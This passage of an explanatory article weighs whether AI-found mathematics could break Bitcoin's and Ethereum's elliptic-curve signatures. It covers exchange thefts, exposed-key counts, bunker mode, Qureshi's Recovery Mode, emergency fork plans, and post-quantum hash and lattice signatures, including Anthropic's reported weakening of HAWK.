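Smaller thefts happen in similar ways. Chainalysis attributed about 44% of the cryptocurrency stolen in 2024 to compromised private keys, usually meaning that someone copied a key or tricked its owner into giving it away. Scam Sniffer, a firm that tracks phishing, counted $494 million lost that year to fake sites that trick people into approving transfers from their wallets.

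Attacks are rising fast, although the firms that count them disagree about the totals. TRM Labs, a blockchain intelligence company, recorded 207 hacks in the first half of 2026, more than double the figure for a year earlier. The security firm CertiK recorded 247 incidents in the third quarter alone, or nearly three a day, with losses of about $1.26 billion. Zhao gave a similar rate at Oxford, saying there had been "three or four" a day in the preceding week. His claim that there used to be "one or two hacks a year" can't be right for the whole industry, since, going by TRM's figures, there were dozens in the first half of 2025.

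AI is a plausible cause of some of this increase. According to 凤凰网, the research group Epoch AI counted about 1,500 reports of serious software flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, and linked the jump to Anthropic's Mythos model. Companies can use such reports to repair their software, but attackers with similar tools can find the same flaws.

No publicly known thief has computed a private key from a properly generated public key on Bitcoin's curve. Thieves have robbed wallets whose software picked its random numbers badly, but they exploited a flaw in the software. As late as 28 November, Coinbase wrote that there was no credible evidence that AI advances already posed a direct threat to its customers' crypto, according to 新浪网's *AI“攻破”加密货币安全？* (2026).

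This record is slightly weaker than it sounds, because a thief who had computed a private key would produce valid signatures, and the theft would look the same on the blockchain as one with a copied key. Investigators can tell the two apart only by finding out how the thief got the key, which they often do after a large theft but seldom after a small one. A thief who used the method widely would be easier to notice, because coins left untouched for years at exposed addresses would start to move.

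### Does Zhao's ranking answer Drake?

Zhao ranked the risks by what is hurting people now. This is good advice for someone with a few thousand dollars in a phone wallet, who is far more likely to lose the money to a fake support message next month than to new mathematics that breaks Bitcoin or Ethereum signatures.

Past losses don't show whether AI could break ECDSA, because losses from broken signatures would be zero until the first break, whether or not one was coming. Phishing happens every day, so past losses are a good guide to it, but they are a poor guide to a one-time event that would affect every exposed address. The damage would also be harder to repair. Binance could promise to reimburse its customers after losing $6.3 billion, but nobody could reimburse everyone who holds Bitcoin.

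Zhao's ranking is right only if the chance of a break is very small, as a rough calculation shows. At the late-October price of about $81,000, the 6.26 million bitcoin with exposed public keys were worth about $500 billion. The third-quarter losses reported by CertiK and the Binance theft add up to about $7.6 billion. A 1.5% chance of losing all the exposed bitcoin means an expected loss of about the same amount, and those four months of ordinary theft were unusually bad. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the expected loss falls to $50 million, and Zhao's ranking is clearly right. The calculation ignores Ethereum and the collapse in price that would follow a break. In his posts, Zhao gives no reason to think the chance is very small except his confidence in the cryptography.

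Defending against the two kinds of risk also competes for money and staff less than his ranking suggests. Filtering network traffic would not stop someone who can compute private keys, and hiding public keys would not have protected Binance's hot wallet, but a large exchange can afford both defenses.

### Who gains from which answer

BitGo went public in January 2026. Its clients pay it to keep private keys secret, so it would suffer if they believed anyone could compute those keys. But it also offers quantum protection, and moderate worry is good for that business. Belshe questioned Project Eleven's motives, and people could now use the same argument against him.

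Binance held about $162.8 billion in custody, according to its 2025 annual report, and it depends on customers not all leaving at once. When it reopened withdrawals after the theft, customers took out $3.6 billion, about 2%, while Zhao said he had expected 20% or more. A public warning that Binance's wallets were unsafe could do more damage than those withdrawals did. Zhao also had a reason to blame AI for the theft, because that sounds better than saying an employee ran a stranger's code, but he admitted the failure of procedure too.

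Wise points out that Drake, who works on Ethereum's post-quantum defences, had spent months warning about quantum computers and had co-written Google's March paper on the subject. His reputation would benefit if the danger proves real. But a panic would hurt Ethereum too, and a false alarm would make people less likely to listen to his next warning.

These interests don't prove anyone wrong, but they make some statements more credible than others. Zhao's admission that Binance employees ignored basic procedures was embarrassing and expensive for him, so it deserves more trust than his assurance that the cryptography is safe.

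## Why did Haseeb Qureshi call bunker mode doomerism and still urge protective measures?

Belshe and Zhao denied that AI would break the signatures. Haseeb Qureshi, Dragonfly's managing partner, took the possibility seriously but criticized bunker mode, Drake's response to it. On 7 October he called the warning "a very sober call" and said the risk came from conventional mathematics, in the form of a new method that runs on ordinary computers rather than a quantum machine. On 8 October he called bunker mode "cryptographic doomerism".

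Qureshi probably hadn't changed his mind about the risk overnight. He objected to bunker mode, which asks each holder to hide their own coins. The alternative he proposed, Cryptographic Recovery Mode, is a backup for the whole network in case ECDSA fails, and he would be unlikely to design one for a failure he thought impossible. "Doomerism" was a poor word for his objection, and anyone who saw only the second post could think he shared Lindell's view. It was also a little unfair to Drake, who had told holders not to rush and had promised to speed up work on new signatures.

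Qureshi had been thinking about broken elliptic curves for months. In April, on the podcast episode Bankless' *ROLLUP* (2026), he called the quantum threat "crypto's Y2K", after the date bug that programmers had to fix before 2000. He meant that the problem was real and would be catastrophic if ignored, but that engineers knew how to fix it and people would later wonder why they had worried. The comparison suits a mathematical break less well, because everyone knew when the year 2000 would start, whereas a new method of breaking the curves could arrive without notice.

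Qureshi changed his assessment in December. According to EconoTimes' *Dragonfly Managing Partner Says ECC Migration Timeline Could Be Months, Not Years*, he said on or shortly before 4 December that the evidence leaned towards elliptic-curve cryptography being weakened, though perhaps not fatally, and that networks might have to leave it within months. He cited Drake's confidence and the odds on the prediction market Polymarket. These are not independent evidence, since Polymarket traders could also read Drake's posts.

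### Can a coin be safe and worthless?

Qureshi argues against bunker mode on economic grounds. Someone who moves 10 bitcoin to a fresh address may still have 10 bitcoin after signatures are broken, but the coins' value depends on what other people will pay. If thieves are emptying other addresses and selling the coins in bulk, the price could collapse for everyone, including holders who took precautions. On this view, individual precautions can't replace a network-wide one.

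If Bitcoin's signatures were broken, the 6.26 million bitcoin with exposed public keys could be sold. That equals about 38 years of new supply, since miners create about 450 bitcoin a day. For comparison, the German state of Saxony sold almost 50,000 seized bitcoin in June and July 2024. The price fell from about $65,000 to below $54,000 during the sale, partly because creditors of the failed exchange Mt. Gox were about to receive their coins, and it recovered within weeks. After a break, unlike during Saxony's sale, buyers would not know how much was left to sell and would have reason to doubt Bitcoin itself.

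Still, a holder whose coins lose 80% of their value is better off than one whose coins are stolen. Each coin moved out of reach also leaves thieves with less to sell. Qureshi's argument therefore shows that bunker mode is not enough, not that it is useless, and the argument's strength depends on the kind of break.

The argument is strongest if the method is fast, cheap and public. Many thieves would race for the same coins, and each would want to sell before the others. Hiding a public key would do little to support the price during that week of selling.

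A partial break might cut the work from 2^128 steps to 2^90, still far more than Drake thinks a GPU cluster could manage. Attackers would have no stolen coins to sell, but the price might fall anyway because buyers would expect the attack to improve. Only a credible plan to replace the signatures, not a fresh address, would protect against that fear. Qureshi's conclusion still holds in this case, but not because of mass selling.

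Drake's argument is stronger if the break is slow, with each key taking a week on a large cluster. Researchers attribute about 1.1 million bitcoin to Nakamoto, mostly in some 22,000 separate lots of 50 coins. A thief working through these lots with one cluster would get 2,600 bitcoin a year, less than miners produce in six days. To flood the market, the thief would need addresses that hold tens of thousands of coins, and those belong mostly to exchanges and other large custodians. These custodians are few enough to move their coins in an orderly way, and Drake had asked large holders to go first. If they did, they would remove much of the selling that Qureshi fears without any change to the network.

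Qureshi's argument is weakest when only one attacker knows the method. A lone thief who wants money has reason to sell slowly to keep the price up. Holders with hidden keys would then keep their coins and most of the coins' value, while the thief stole from exposed addresses one at a time. A hostile government might prefer to crash the market, and in that case Qureshi's argument would hold.

### How Cryptographic Recovery Mode would work

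Qureshi proposes that holders prepare a hash-based backup signature while ECDSA still works, and that the network switch to it if ECDSA fails. In *Dragonfly：AI 或加速密码学风险，区块链需要提前设计恢复模式*, he argues under his online name, hosseeb (2026), that blockchains should design this recovery mode in advance. The article appeared in Chinese translation on 29 November, before the US government's warnings.

The simplest hash-based signature, which Leslie Lamport published in 1979, shows why the backup could survive. Wallet software picks 512 random secrets, two for each of the 256 bits in a message's hash. It hashes every secret and condenses the results into one short string, the backup public key. To sign, the owner reveals one secret from each pair, the first if the corresponding bit is 0 and the second if it is 1, along with the hashes of the unrevealed secrets. Anyone can then hash the revealed secrets,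 condense all the hashes, and check that the result matches the registered key. The scheme uses no elliptic curves, so a forger would have to reverse the hash function.

Each set of secrets is safe for only one signature, because a second signature would reveal more of the secrets and help a forger. This limit is inconvenient for everyday payments but matters much less in an emergency, when the owner needs to sign just one message naming a new permanent key.

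Account owners have to register a backup before anyone can compute their private keys. Today they would prove ownership with an ECDSA signature, but a thief who had computed the private key could produce the same proof and register a different backup. A workable scheme therefore needs two further rules: a registered owner can change the backup only by using the existing one, and the network ignores any registration made after a cut-off date that falls before the first theft.

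When the switch comes, validators, who check and approve blocks on networks such as Ethereum, must stop accepting transactions that carry only an ECDSA signature, or thieves could keep spending. Validators then accept backup signatures from registered accounts, which lets the owners regain control. This does not recover coins that a thief has already moved, because returning them would mean rewriting the blockchain's history.

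Recovery Mode and bunker mode can conflict, because an owner who registers a backup from a fresh address with an ordinary transaction reveals the public key that bunker mode was meant to hide. The owner can avoid this by signing the registration privately, publishing only its hash, and revealing the rest if the emergency comes. The date of the hash then proves that the registration is older than the break.

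Qureshi's Recovery Mode relies as much as bunker mode does on Drake's belief that hash functions will outlast elliptic curves. Lindell questioned that belief.

### Owners who never register

Many people would not register. Some have lost their keys, some have died, and others don't read crypto news. The network has no way to distinguish these groups. If it still accepts their ECDSA signatures after the switch, thieves take the coins, but if it doesn't, an owner who returns from five years abroad finds the account frozen.

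In April, while discussing quantum computers, Qureshi told Bankless that people would delete the coins that nobody could upgrade, including Nakamoto's, but would refuse to admit it until the last moment. He reasoned that nobody wants an attacker to crack billions of dollars' worth of bitcoin and sell it, an argument he later used against bunker mode. The podcast's host, David Hoffman, said the investor Nick Carter also expected this but disliked it because it would violate Nakamoto's property rights, and Qureshi replied that people would get over it.

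He may be right about how people will behave, but destroying coins to support the price of everyone else's is a large concession for a currency whose main promise is that nobody can confiscate it. His prediction also weakens the case for waiting. A mathematical break gives no warning, so a community that will agree only at the last moment could easily agree too late.

Ethereum has another group that can't register. Much of its value sits in smart contracts, programs that hold and move money by fixed rules, and some of them check ECDSA signatures in their own code. New rules for ordinary accounts wouldn't change that code. Qureshi had pointed out in April, when he was worried about software bugs, that many contracts can't be changed because their developers threw away the keys for doing so, and that obstacle applies here too.

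### Who declares the emergency?

Someone has to decide when to switch, probably on poor evidence. Switching too early would freeze unregistered owners' money unnecessarily, and switching too late would fail to prevent the theft of the coins.

The US government's warning in December was a small example of this. According to Schneier (2026) in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the NSA announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, but it did not name the systems. The same day, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded from the guidance that two widely used families of 256-bit curves, neither of which includes Bitcoin's, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The security specialist Ryan Hurst was less confident about what the same list of algorithms implied.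 In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) points out that the larger curve and the RSA keys the agency still allows were already in its earlier guidance, so they would have appeared with or without a new attack. Thousands of validators are unlikely to agree within hours if two specialists can disagree this much about one document.

An automatic trigger would avoid the argument. Drake discussed one in a 2018 post on Ethereum's research forum called *Cryptographic canaries and backups*. The network offers a reward that someone can collect only by breaking the scheme, and claiming it triggers the switch to a backup. This works well if the first person to find a method is honest, or wants quick and legal money. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would leave the reward alone and steal from richer addresses, and those thefts would look like ordinary cases of copied keys. Recovery Mode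 might then never start in the case where bunker mode protects holders best.

If validators vote to declare the emergency, an attacker might be able to forge their votes. Ethereum's validators sign votes with BLS signatures, which use a different elliptic curve from ECDSA's. An attack on ECDSA's curve might not work on the BLS curve, but a general advance could affect both. A safe trigger would need its own hash-based signatures.

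Ethereum has responded quickly to a theft before, which is mildly encouraging. After a thief drained The DAO, an investment fund built on Ethereum, in June 2016, the community changed the network's rules and returned the money in just over a month. A minority refused the change and kept the old blockchain going as Ethereum Classic. The community had that much time only because the fund's own code locked the stolen coins for several weeks, a delay that a thief with private keys would not face.

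EconoTimes reports that Qureshi thinks AI could help programmers replace the cryptography while existing tests continue to pass, but that building social consensus quickly would be harder.

### Could Bitcoin adopt it?

Bitcoin relies on miners, not Ethereum-style validators, to assemble blocks, and thousands of independently run computers, called nodes, reject any block that breaks the rules. Miners could refuse to include ECDSA payments for a few days, but nodes would still accept a block from any miner who included them. A lasting switch needs new rules in the software that miners and nodes run.

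The switch could be a soft fork, a change that only tightens the rules, so that old software still accepts the new blocks. The network would still require the old signature as a formality, along with the backup. In December 2024 the Bitcoin developer Matt Corallo suggested something close to Recovery Mode for holders who use Taproot. Their wallets would hide a hash-based key inside an ordinary-looking address, and if quantum computers arrived, a later soft fork would turn off the elliptic-curve route and leave the hidden one. Holders would register by moving their coins to such an address. But Taproot addresses show a public key from the start, so these holders would be relying on the network to turn off the old route in time.

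Block space is another constraint. The smallest signature in the hash-based standard that NIST published in 2024 is 7,856 bytes, about a hundred times the size of an ECDSA signature. A Bitcoin block has room for fewer than 500 of them, so the network could process about 70,000 a day. If the owners of 50 million addresses each had to make one recovery transaction, the queue would last about two years, even with no other payments. One-time signatures can be several times smaller, which would shorten the queue. But the richest owners would pay to go first, so small holders could still wait a long time.

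Bitcoin's users have acted fast when the fault was obvious. In August 2010, someone exploited a bug to create 184 billion bitcoin. Everyone agreed that those coins should not exist, and Nakamoto released a fix within hours. But Taproot, an upgrade that few people opposed, took almost four years from proposal to activation. Freezing innocent people's coins would probably meet far more resistance.

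### Earlier plans for the same emergency

Similar proposals predate Qureshi's, and one of them doesn't require owners to register. In March 2024 Vitalik Buterin posted *How to hard-fork to save most users' funds in a quantum emergency*, a plan for the case in which thieves get quantum computers before Ethereum has changed its signatures. The plan depends on the way most wallets make a private key, which is by putting a seed phrase, a list of 12 or 24 words, through a series of hashes. Someone who computes the private key from the public key still can't work back through the hashes to the seed.

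Buterin proposed that Ethereum first undo every block added after large-scale theft became clear, and then disable ordinary transactions. Owners would regain their accounts by proving that they know the secret that generated their private key. They would use a STARK, a type of proof that relies on hash functions and doesn't reveal the secret. Each proof would also install new rules for the account, including a safer signature. Buterin wrote about quantum computers, but the plan doesn't depend on how the thief got the private key, so it would work equally well after a mathematical break that left hash functions secure.

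This plan helps the forgetful owners whom Qureshi's plan would leave out, but it needs more complicated software, and undoing blocks would cancel honest payments as well as thefts. That may be tolerable if the theft starts suddenly and everyone sees it. After a slow or secret break, there might be no clear point to go back to, and undoing months of payments would do more damage than many thefts.

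In 2025 the Bitcoin developer Jameson Lopp and several colleagues proposed fixed deadlines instead of an emergency switch. Some years after Bitcoin gained quantum-resistant addresses, the network would stop accepting payments to old addresses, and later it would reject any spending from them that used the old signatures. A possible final stage would let owners who had missed the deadlines recover their coins with a proof based on their seed phrase. With deadlines, nobody would have to declare an emergency, but a schedule of several years would not protect coins if the signatures were broken within months.

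Proofs based on a seed also fail for some of the largest holdings. Nakamoto's coins date from before 2012, when Bitcoin developers introduced the standard way of deriving many keys from one seed, and early wallets picked each private key at random. Some modern custodians also have no seed to base a proof on, because they use the kind of shared signing that Lindell works on. Those custodians would have to register a backup in advance, as Qureshi proposes.

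## Would moving coins to fresh addresses protect them?

A holder can move coins to a fresh address immediately without anyone's permission, whereas adding a backup signature requires the whole network to agree. The move helps only against a thief who has to see the public key first, and only until the holder spends from the new address.

### How a public key becomes visible

Spending from a Bitcoin address publishes the public key with the signature, and the key stays on the blockchain permanently. The hash no longer protects any coins left at that address or sent there later.

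*Measuring Bitcoin's Quantum-Exposed Supply*, a May 2026 report from the blockchain data firm Glassnode, calls this operational exposure. It uses "structural exposure" for coins whose address type reveals the public key from the start. These include coins from Bitcoin's first years, which miners often received directly at a public key, and coins in Taproot addresses, a type introduced in 2021.

A careful Bitcoin user can easily avoid operational exposure, because one transaction can pay several addresses. Someone who has 10 bitcoin and owes 1 can send the other 9 to a new address of their own in the same transaction, and many wallets do this automatically.

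On Ethereum, the money normally stays in the account that signed the transaction. The transaction doesn't include the public key, but anyone can compute it from the signature, as the network does. An account's first payment therefore reveals the public key for all the ether and tokens left in it. The same key usually works on dozens of related networks, so even a small payment on one exposes the account on all of them. Torpey quotes Bitcoin Magazine reporter Juan Galt on the difference in habits: "Only an Ethereum developer would think that not reusing addresses is 'Bunker mode'".

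Somebody may know an address's public key even if the address has never sent a transaction. People sign messages with their Ethereum accounts to log in to websites or place orders, and whoever receives a signed message can compute the key. Some Bitcoin wallet apps send a master public key to their maker's servers so that the servers can look up all of a customer's balances. The blockchain doesn't show these keys, but the companies have them, and so would anyone who hacked the companies.

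### How much bitcoin is exposed

According to Stone, the October count of 6.26 million exposed bitcoin, about 31% of the supply, comes from Glassnode co-founder Rafael Schultze-Kraft. Address reuse exposes 4.33 million of these coins and address type exposes 1.94 million, which add up to 6.27 million because of rounding. Exchanges held about 1.8 million of the exposed coins, which made up 57% of the bitcoin they held.

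*Bitcoin Quantum Risk* (Jones, 2026) reports that the total had risen to 7.12 million by 10 November. Glassnode gave the November breakdown in percentages, which the table converts into coins. The reuse figure includes the exchange coins.

| Bitcoin with exposed keys | May 2026 | October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through address reuse | 4.12 million | 4.33 million | about 5.19 million |
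| Through address type | 1.92 million | 1.94 million | about 1.93 million |
| Total | 6.04 million | 6.26 million | 7.12 million |
| Of which on exchanges | about 1.65 million | about 1.8 million | about 2.33 million |

While Drake was asking large holders to hide their keys, measured exposure rose by about 860,000 bitcoin, with exchanges accounting for more than half of the increase. A few big custodians could cause a rise that large in a month by reusing addresses. If Glassnode changed which wallets it attributes to exchanges, that could explain some of the exchange figure, but not the total.

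Other counts fall in the same range. EconoTimes' *About 6.9 Million Bitcoin Are Held at Addresses With Exposed Public Keys* (2026) cites an estimate of about 6 million bitcoin from the research firm Bernstein.

Comparable figures for Ethereum are scarce. The consultancy Deloitte estimated several years ago that more than 65% of all ether was in accounts with exposed keys, about twice Bitcoin's share. The estimate is old, but one would expect a high share on a network where people keep the same account for years.

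### Which coins could move

Owners could protect the 4.33 million bitcoin at reused addresses in the October count, 69% of the exposed total, by moving them. Jones quotes Glassnode's summary: "Moving those coins to a fresh address ends this exposure". About 230,000 more are exposed by address type but aren't among the very old coins, and their owners could move them to an address type that hides the key. That would bring the share that could be protected to 73%. The true share is lower because some people who reused addresses have since lost their keys.

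The remaining coins, about 1.71 million, date from Bitcoin's early years and include those attributed to Nakamoto. Any of them whose private keys are lost will stay exposed unless the network changes its rules.

Some of these old coins do still have owners. CoinLab's *Satoshi-era bitcoin moves hit at least 2,350 BTC in a day* (2026) cites a finding by the analysis firm Chainalysis that 27 transactions in early December moved 1,350 bitcoin untouched since before 2011. That is 50 coins per transaction, the reward for mining a block in those years. A thief who could compute private keys would also go after coins like these, but these moved from addresses that show the public key to addresses that hide it, which looks more like an owner taking precautions. The blockchain alone can't prove it. Either way, the 1,350 coins are less than a thousandth of the old ones.

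The coins on exchanges are the easiest large group to deal with, since a few dozen companies control them. Glassnode's May figures differ enormously from one company to the next:

- Coinbase had exposed keys for only 5% of its bitcoin, and Fidelity and Cash App for about 2%.
- Grayscale, which runs investment funds, was at about 50% and Binance at 85%.
- Bitfinex and Robinhood were at 100%.

Glassnode warns against reading these numbers as a ranking of security or solvency. They do show that Drake chose his targets well, since the companies he named, according to Wise, include Binance, Robinhood and Bitfinex. They also make Lindell's objection seem odd, because his employer, whatever its reasons, already did most of what Drake was asking for while running a very large exchange.

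Governments had also moved coins to fresh addresses. Glassnode found no exposed keys among the bitcoin held by the United States, the United Kingdom or El Salvador. In August 2025, El Salvador moved its reserve of about 6,270 bitcoin from a single address to fourteen new ones, citing quantum computers as the reason.

### A week or five minutes

How well a fresh address protects coins depends on how long a thief needs to compute its private key. Suppose a holder with 10 bitcoin at a fresh address pays a car dealer 1 bitcoin and sends the other 9 to a second fresh address in the same transaction. The first address's public key becomes visible as the payment spreads through the network. Miners add a block about every ten minutes, and most merchants treat a payment as final after six blocks, or roughly an hour.

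If computing the private key takes a week, as in Drake's definition of a break, the thief gets the key at noon the following Monday and finds the old address empty. If she had left the 9 bitcoin there, the thief would take them.

Blocks arrive at random, and the chance that none has arrived after t minutes is e^(−t/10). If the thief takes five minutes to find her key, that chance is 61%, so her payment would probably still be unconfirmed at that point. The thief could then sign a rival payment of all 10 bitcoin and offer miners a higher fee. She could reduce the danger by sending her payment privately to a miner she trusts.

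Google's March estimate that an attack would take minutes refers to this faster kind of attack and assumes a quantum computer that doesn't exist yet. Glassnode calls this risk "on-spend" exposure and leaves it out of its counts, so the 69% of exposed coins that moving could protect would be safe only until their owners spent them.

Ethereum payments are harder to intercept than Bitcoin payments because Ethereum adds a block every twelve seconds. A thief who needed five minutes would normally be about 25 blocks late. Ethereum users are more exposed between payments than during them, so Drake wants them to send any remaining funds to a new account immediately after paying.

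Joe Burnett, who works on bitcoin strategy at the company Strive, argued on 29 November that Bitcoin's hash and signature rest on different mathematics, so if one failed, holders would have time to move their coins and developers time to upgrade the network, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC)’s Two Cryptographic Layers Could Buy Time if AI Threatens Them* (2026). His argument holds up well if the hash fails first, because the signature would still stop a thief. If the signature scheme, ECDSA, fails first, coins at fresh addresses are safe where they are, but their owners still need an ECDSA signature to move them. They could move them safely if an attack took a week, but if it took five minutes, they would have to leave the coins alone until the network had new signatures.

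### How people lose coins by moving them

Buterin has lost more to botched migrations than to hacks. He is only one person, but he has used Ethereum for as long as anyone, so beginners will make more of these mistakes than he has.

Professionals also send coins to the wrong address. In October 2022 the exchange Crypto.com meant to move 320,000 ether, then worth about $400 million, to new cold storage (wallets kept offline), but mistakenly sent it to an account at another exchange, Gate.io. Gate.io returned the ether, but nobody could have forced it to do so through the blockchain. If the address had belonged to no one, the ether would have been lost.

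Bunker mode also conflicts with the usual way of testing a backup. Before moving a large sum, a careful person sends a little to the new address and then spends it, to prove that the backup of the private key works. Spending it reveals the public key, so the address is no longer fresh. The person could instead test a different address made from the same seed phrase, or restore the backup on a second device and check that it produces the same address. But these tests take more understanding, and people in a hurry will skip them.

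Exchanges have the staff to do this properly, but they face different problems. They keep most of their customers' coins in cold storage, and every transfer out of it requires several people to approve a transaction on their screens. The thieves who robbed Bybit in 2025 struck during such a transfer. Moving all the reserves at once would give thieves many more such opportunities. Customers also save their deposit addresses and use them for years, so an exchange that empties an old address has to keep watching it and moving out any coins that arrive.

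For money in Ethereum's smart contracts, a fresh address may not help. A contract has no private key, but an owner's account often controls it, and if that account has ever signed anything, its public key is visible. Only some contracts let the owner transfer control to a new account. People who lock up ether to become validators can't change their withdrawal address once they have set it. To use a new one, they have to stop validating, wait in a queue that was more than forty days long in September 2025, and start again.

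Other contracts rely on different cryptography. Halvorsen (2026), in *Buterin*, reports that the Ethereum Foundation told users of Tornado Cash, a service that mixes people's coins to hide where they came from, to withdraw their money because the foundation considered a curve named BN254 insecure. Hiding the public keys of their own accounts would not have protected that money. Halvorsen also reports Buterin's view that the cryptography validators use is no longer comfortably safe.

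### Who would exploit a rush

A mass migration would also help phishers, as Bourdon of Trezor warned, and they already know whom to contact. On 24 October, less than three weeks after Drake's post, Keystone, which makes devices for storing private keys, told customers that an intruder had obtained their names, contact details, shipping addresses and orders. Onchain Diary's *Keystone Data Breach* notes that, according to the company, no private keys or seed phrases leaked. But phishers can still use a list of device owners and their home addresses. In April 2025, customers of Ledger, another maker, received paper letters telling them to enter their seed phrase for a security update.

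No figures exist for how much a migration scare would add to phishing losses. It would probably add some, mostly among people with small holdings and no security staff.

### Who should move first

Drake had allowed for much of this by asking for a gradual migration that started with the largest holders, so he and Buterin barely disagree about how quickly to move coins. On 3 December, Drake urged Binance in particular to move its exposed cold storage, according to Basis Desk's *Drake Warns of AI Threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum Curves* (2026), an AI-written news item.

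A careful migration takes a large exchange weeks or months. His worst-case timeline was also months, so an exchange that waited for stronger evidence might not finish in time. He also made the call on X, where millions of people saw it, and asking small holders to stay calm couldn't stop them from reading the word "bunker" and moving their savings that night.

The order he proposed is still right, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a holder has a one in a thousand chance of losing the coins during a move. Moving is worthwhile only if theft from the old address is more likely than that. If each attack takes a week, one cluster can get 52 private keys a year, and the thief will start with the richest addresses. An exchange with 20,000 bitcoin at one address would be an early target. Someone with half a bitcoin faces almost no direct risk and would mainly suffer from the fall in price, which,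 as Qureshi pointed out, a fresh address doesn't prevent.

Small holders could therefore wait to see whether large addresses start to empty. Waiting would be a mistake only if the first attack was already fast and cheap enough for a thief to work through small addresses within days. Nobody can rule this out, but it would require more of an unknown method than Drake's definition does.

For most Bitcoin users, the easiest precaution is to follow Nakamoto's old advice to use new addresses and let the old ones empty as they spend, rather than move everything at once. On Ethereum, someone with long-term savings can open a second account, check the backup, send the savings there and never sign anything from that account. This takes a fee and an evening's work. The owner also has to give up lending the coins or earning interest on them, which is why many Ethereum users keep coins on Ethereum.

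## Would upgrades built against quantum computers also stop an AI-found attack?

A fresh address protects coins only until the owner spends from it, so a lasting fix needs signatures that don't depend on elliptic curves. Several people who dismissed Drake's warning, including Belshe, already wanted such signatures because of quantum computers. Adam Back's company, Blockstream, employs researchers who design them for Bitcoin. In January 2026, Coinbase set up an advisory board on quantum computing that included both Lindell and Drake.

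Whether the same upgrade would also stop an attack found by AI depends on what replaces elliptic curves. Designers of post-quantum signatures aim to resist Shor's algorithm and other known quantum attacks, but AI might find a new attack on the replacement scheme itself. The risk differs between the two main families, hash-based and lattice-based signatures.

### Hashes and lattices

Each key in Lamport's hash-based signature scheme, the model for Qureshi's backup, can safely sign only once. SLH-DSA, the hash-based standard that NIST published in 2024, avoids this limit by arranging an enormous number of small keys in a tree of hashes. The short string at the top of the tree is the public key. Each signature uses one of the small keys and includes the hashes that connect it to the top, which makes signatures long. The scheme relies only on hash functions, which Bitcoin and Ethereum already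 use, so it adds almost no new assumptions.

ML-DSA, NIST's main lattice signature, relies on the difficulty of solving equations that are only approximately true because small random errors have been added. The public key is a set of these equations, and the private key is their solution. A computer could solve them almost instantly if there were no errors. The errors turn the task into finding a point in a lattice, a regular grid in hundreds of dimensions, that is very close to a given position. Nobody has published an efficient way to do that in so many dimensions.

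Designers usually give the equations a repeating pattern, called a structured lattice, so that a few numbers generate all the rest. This makes public keys much smaller. FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme without the pattern, has a public key of 9,616 bytes, while ML-KEM, a comparable scheme with it, has one of 800 bytes. But the pattern also gives an attacker something extra to exploit.

The table compares the smallest version of each NIST signature with ECDSA. NIST has selected FN-DSA but has not finished standardizing it. The last column is a rough calculation for blocks filled with simple payments under Bitcoin's current size limit.

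| Signature | Based on | Public key | Signature | Payments per Bitcoin block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA | Elliptic curve | 33 bytes | about 71 bytes | about 7,100 |
| FN-DSA | Structured lattice | 897 bytes | 666 bytes | about 2,000 |
| ML-DSA | Structured lattice | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | about 950 |
| SLH-DSA | Hash function | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | about 480 |

A few extra kilobytes matter more on a blockchain than on a website, because thousands of computers download and check every signature and users pay for the space. A payment signed with SLH-DSA would take up about fifteen times as much space in a Bitcoin block as one signed with ECDSA. Fees would rise unless users agreed to bigger blocks, which they have fought over before.

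Bitcoin could use smaller hash-based signatures than those in NIST's standard, SLH-DSA. That standard lets one key sign up to 2^64 messages, far more than any holder needs. Mikhail Kudinov and Jonas Nick of Blockstream calculated in 2025 that a lower limit would roughly halve the signature size. Nick also proposed a scheme with signatures as short as 324 bytes, but the wallet must keep an exact count of the signatures it has made, and that count can easily be wrong after someone restores an old backup.

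In April 2025, Ethan Heilman, a cryptographer who co-wrote Bitcoin's main post-quantum proposal, suggested another way to save space. A miner would check all the signatures in a block and replace them with a single STARK, the kind of hash-based proof in Buterin's emergency plan. The block would then hold one proof, however long the original signatures were. Bitcoin can't check STARKs today, so this would need a separate change to its rules.

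Eli Ben-Sasson, who co-invented STARKs and runs StarkWare, has long favoured building on hash functions. When he and three colleagues presented STARKs in a 2018 paper, they promoted the technology as resistant to quantum computers because it needs no elliptic curves. He has a commercial interest because StarkWare sells the technology, but the argument applies equally to an attack that AI finds on the curves.

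### Buterin's doubts about lattices

Buterin wrote in October that lattices might take "serious hits" from AI mathematics, and that Ethereum therefore favours hashes. *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* (Ishtiaque, 2026) connects the worry to two lattice techniques, ML-DSA signatures and fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on data without decrypting it. Buterin's reasoning is close to Drake's ranking of curves below hash functions. Lattices, like curves, have a rich mathematical structure, and people have studied their use in cryptography for less time. A network could spend five years moving to lattice signatures and then have to move again.

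EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI May Weaken Some Cryptographic Systems* (2026) reports that in December Buterin thought AI was unlikely to break existing algorithms completely, though some might need longer keys, which would reduce performance. The next size up of ML-DSA has signatures of 3,309 bytes, about a third longer than the size below, which a network could handle if it had planned for the change.

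Longer keys could also protect elliptic curves against some AI-found attacks. A curve with 521-bit keys needs signatures of only about 130 bytes and would leave a wide margin after a modest mathematical advance. Unlike lattice schemes, it would do little against a quantum computer, because Shor's algorithm would need only a somewhat larger machine to break it.

### What Anthropic found

Anthropic has published two sets of results on lattices. In the first, from July, its model Claude Mythos Preview weakened HAWK, a lattice signature that NIST was considering as a future standard. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that recovering a key for the smallest version, HAWK-256, takes 2^38 steps instead of the expected 2^64. Larger HAWK keys remain impractical to attack, but they would have to double in size to regain their intended security, which removes much of the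 scheme's appeal. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, and the person guiding it was not a lattice specialist. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the weakness.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, and Anthropic wrote that the attack doesn't carry over to other lattice schemes. According to The Hacker News (2026), HAWK was the only lattice scheme among the nine candidates left in that round. This was partly because NIST, wanting a fallback, had asked mainly for signatures that did not rely on structured lattices.

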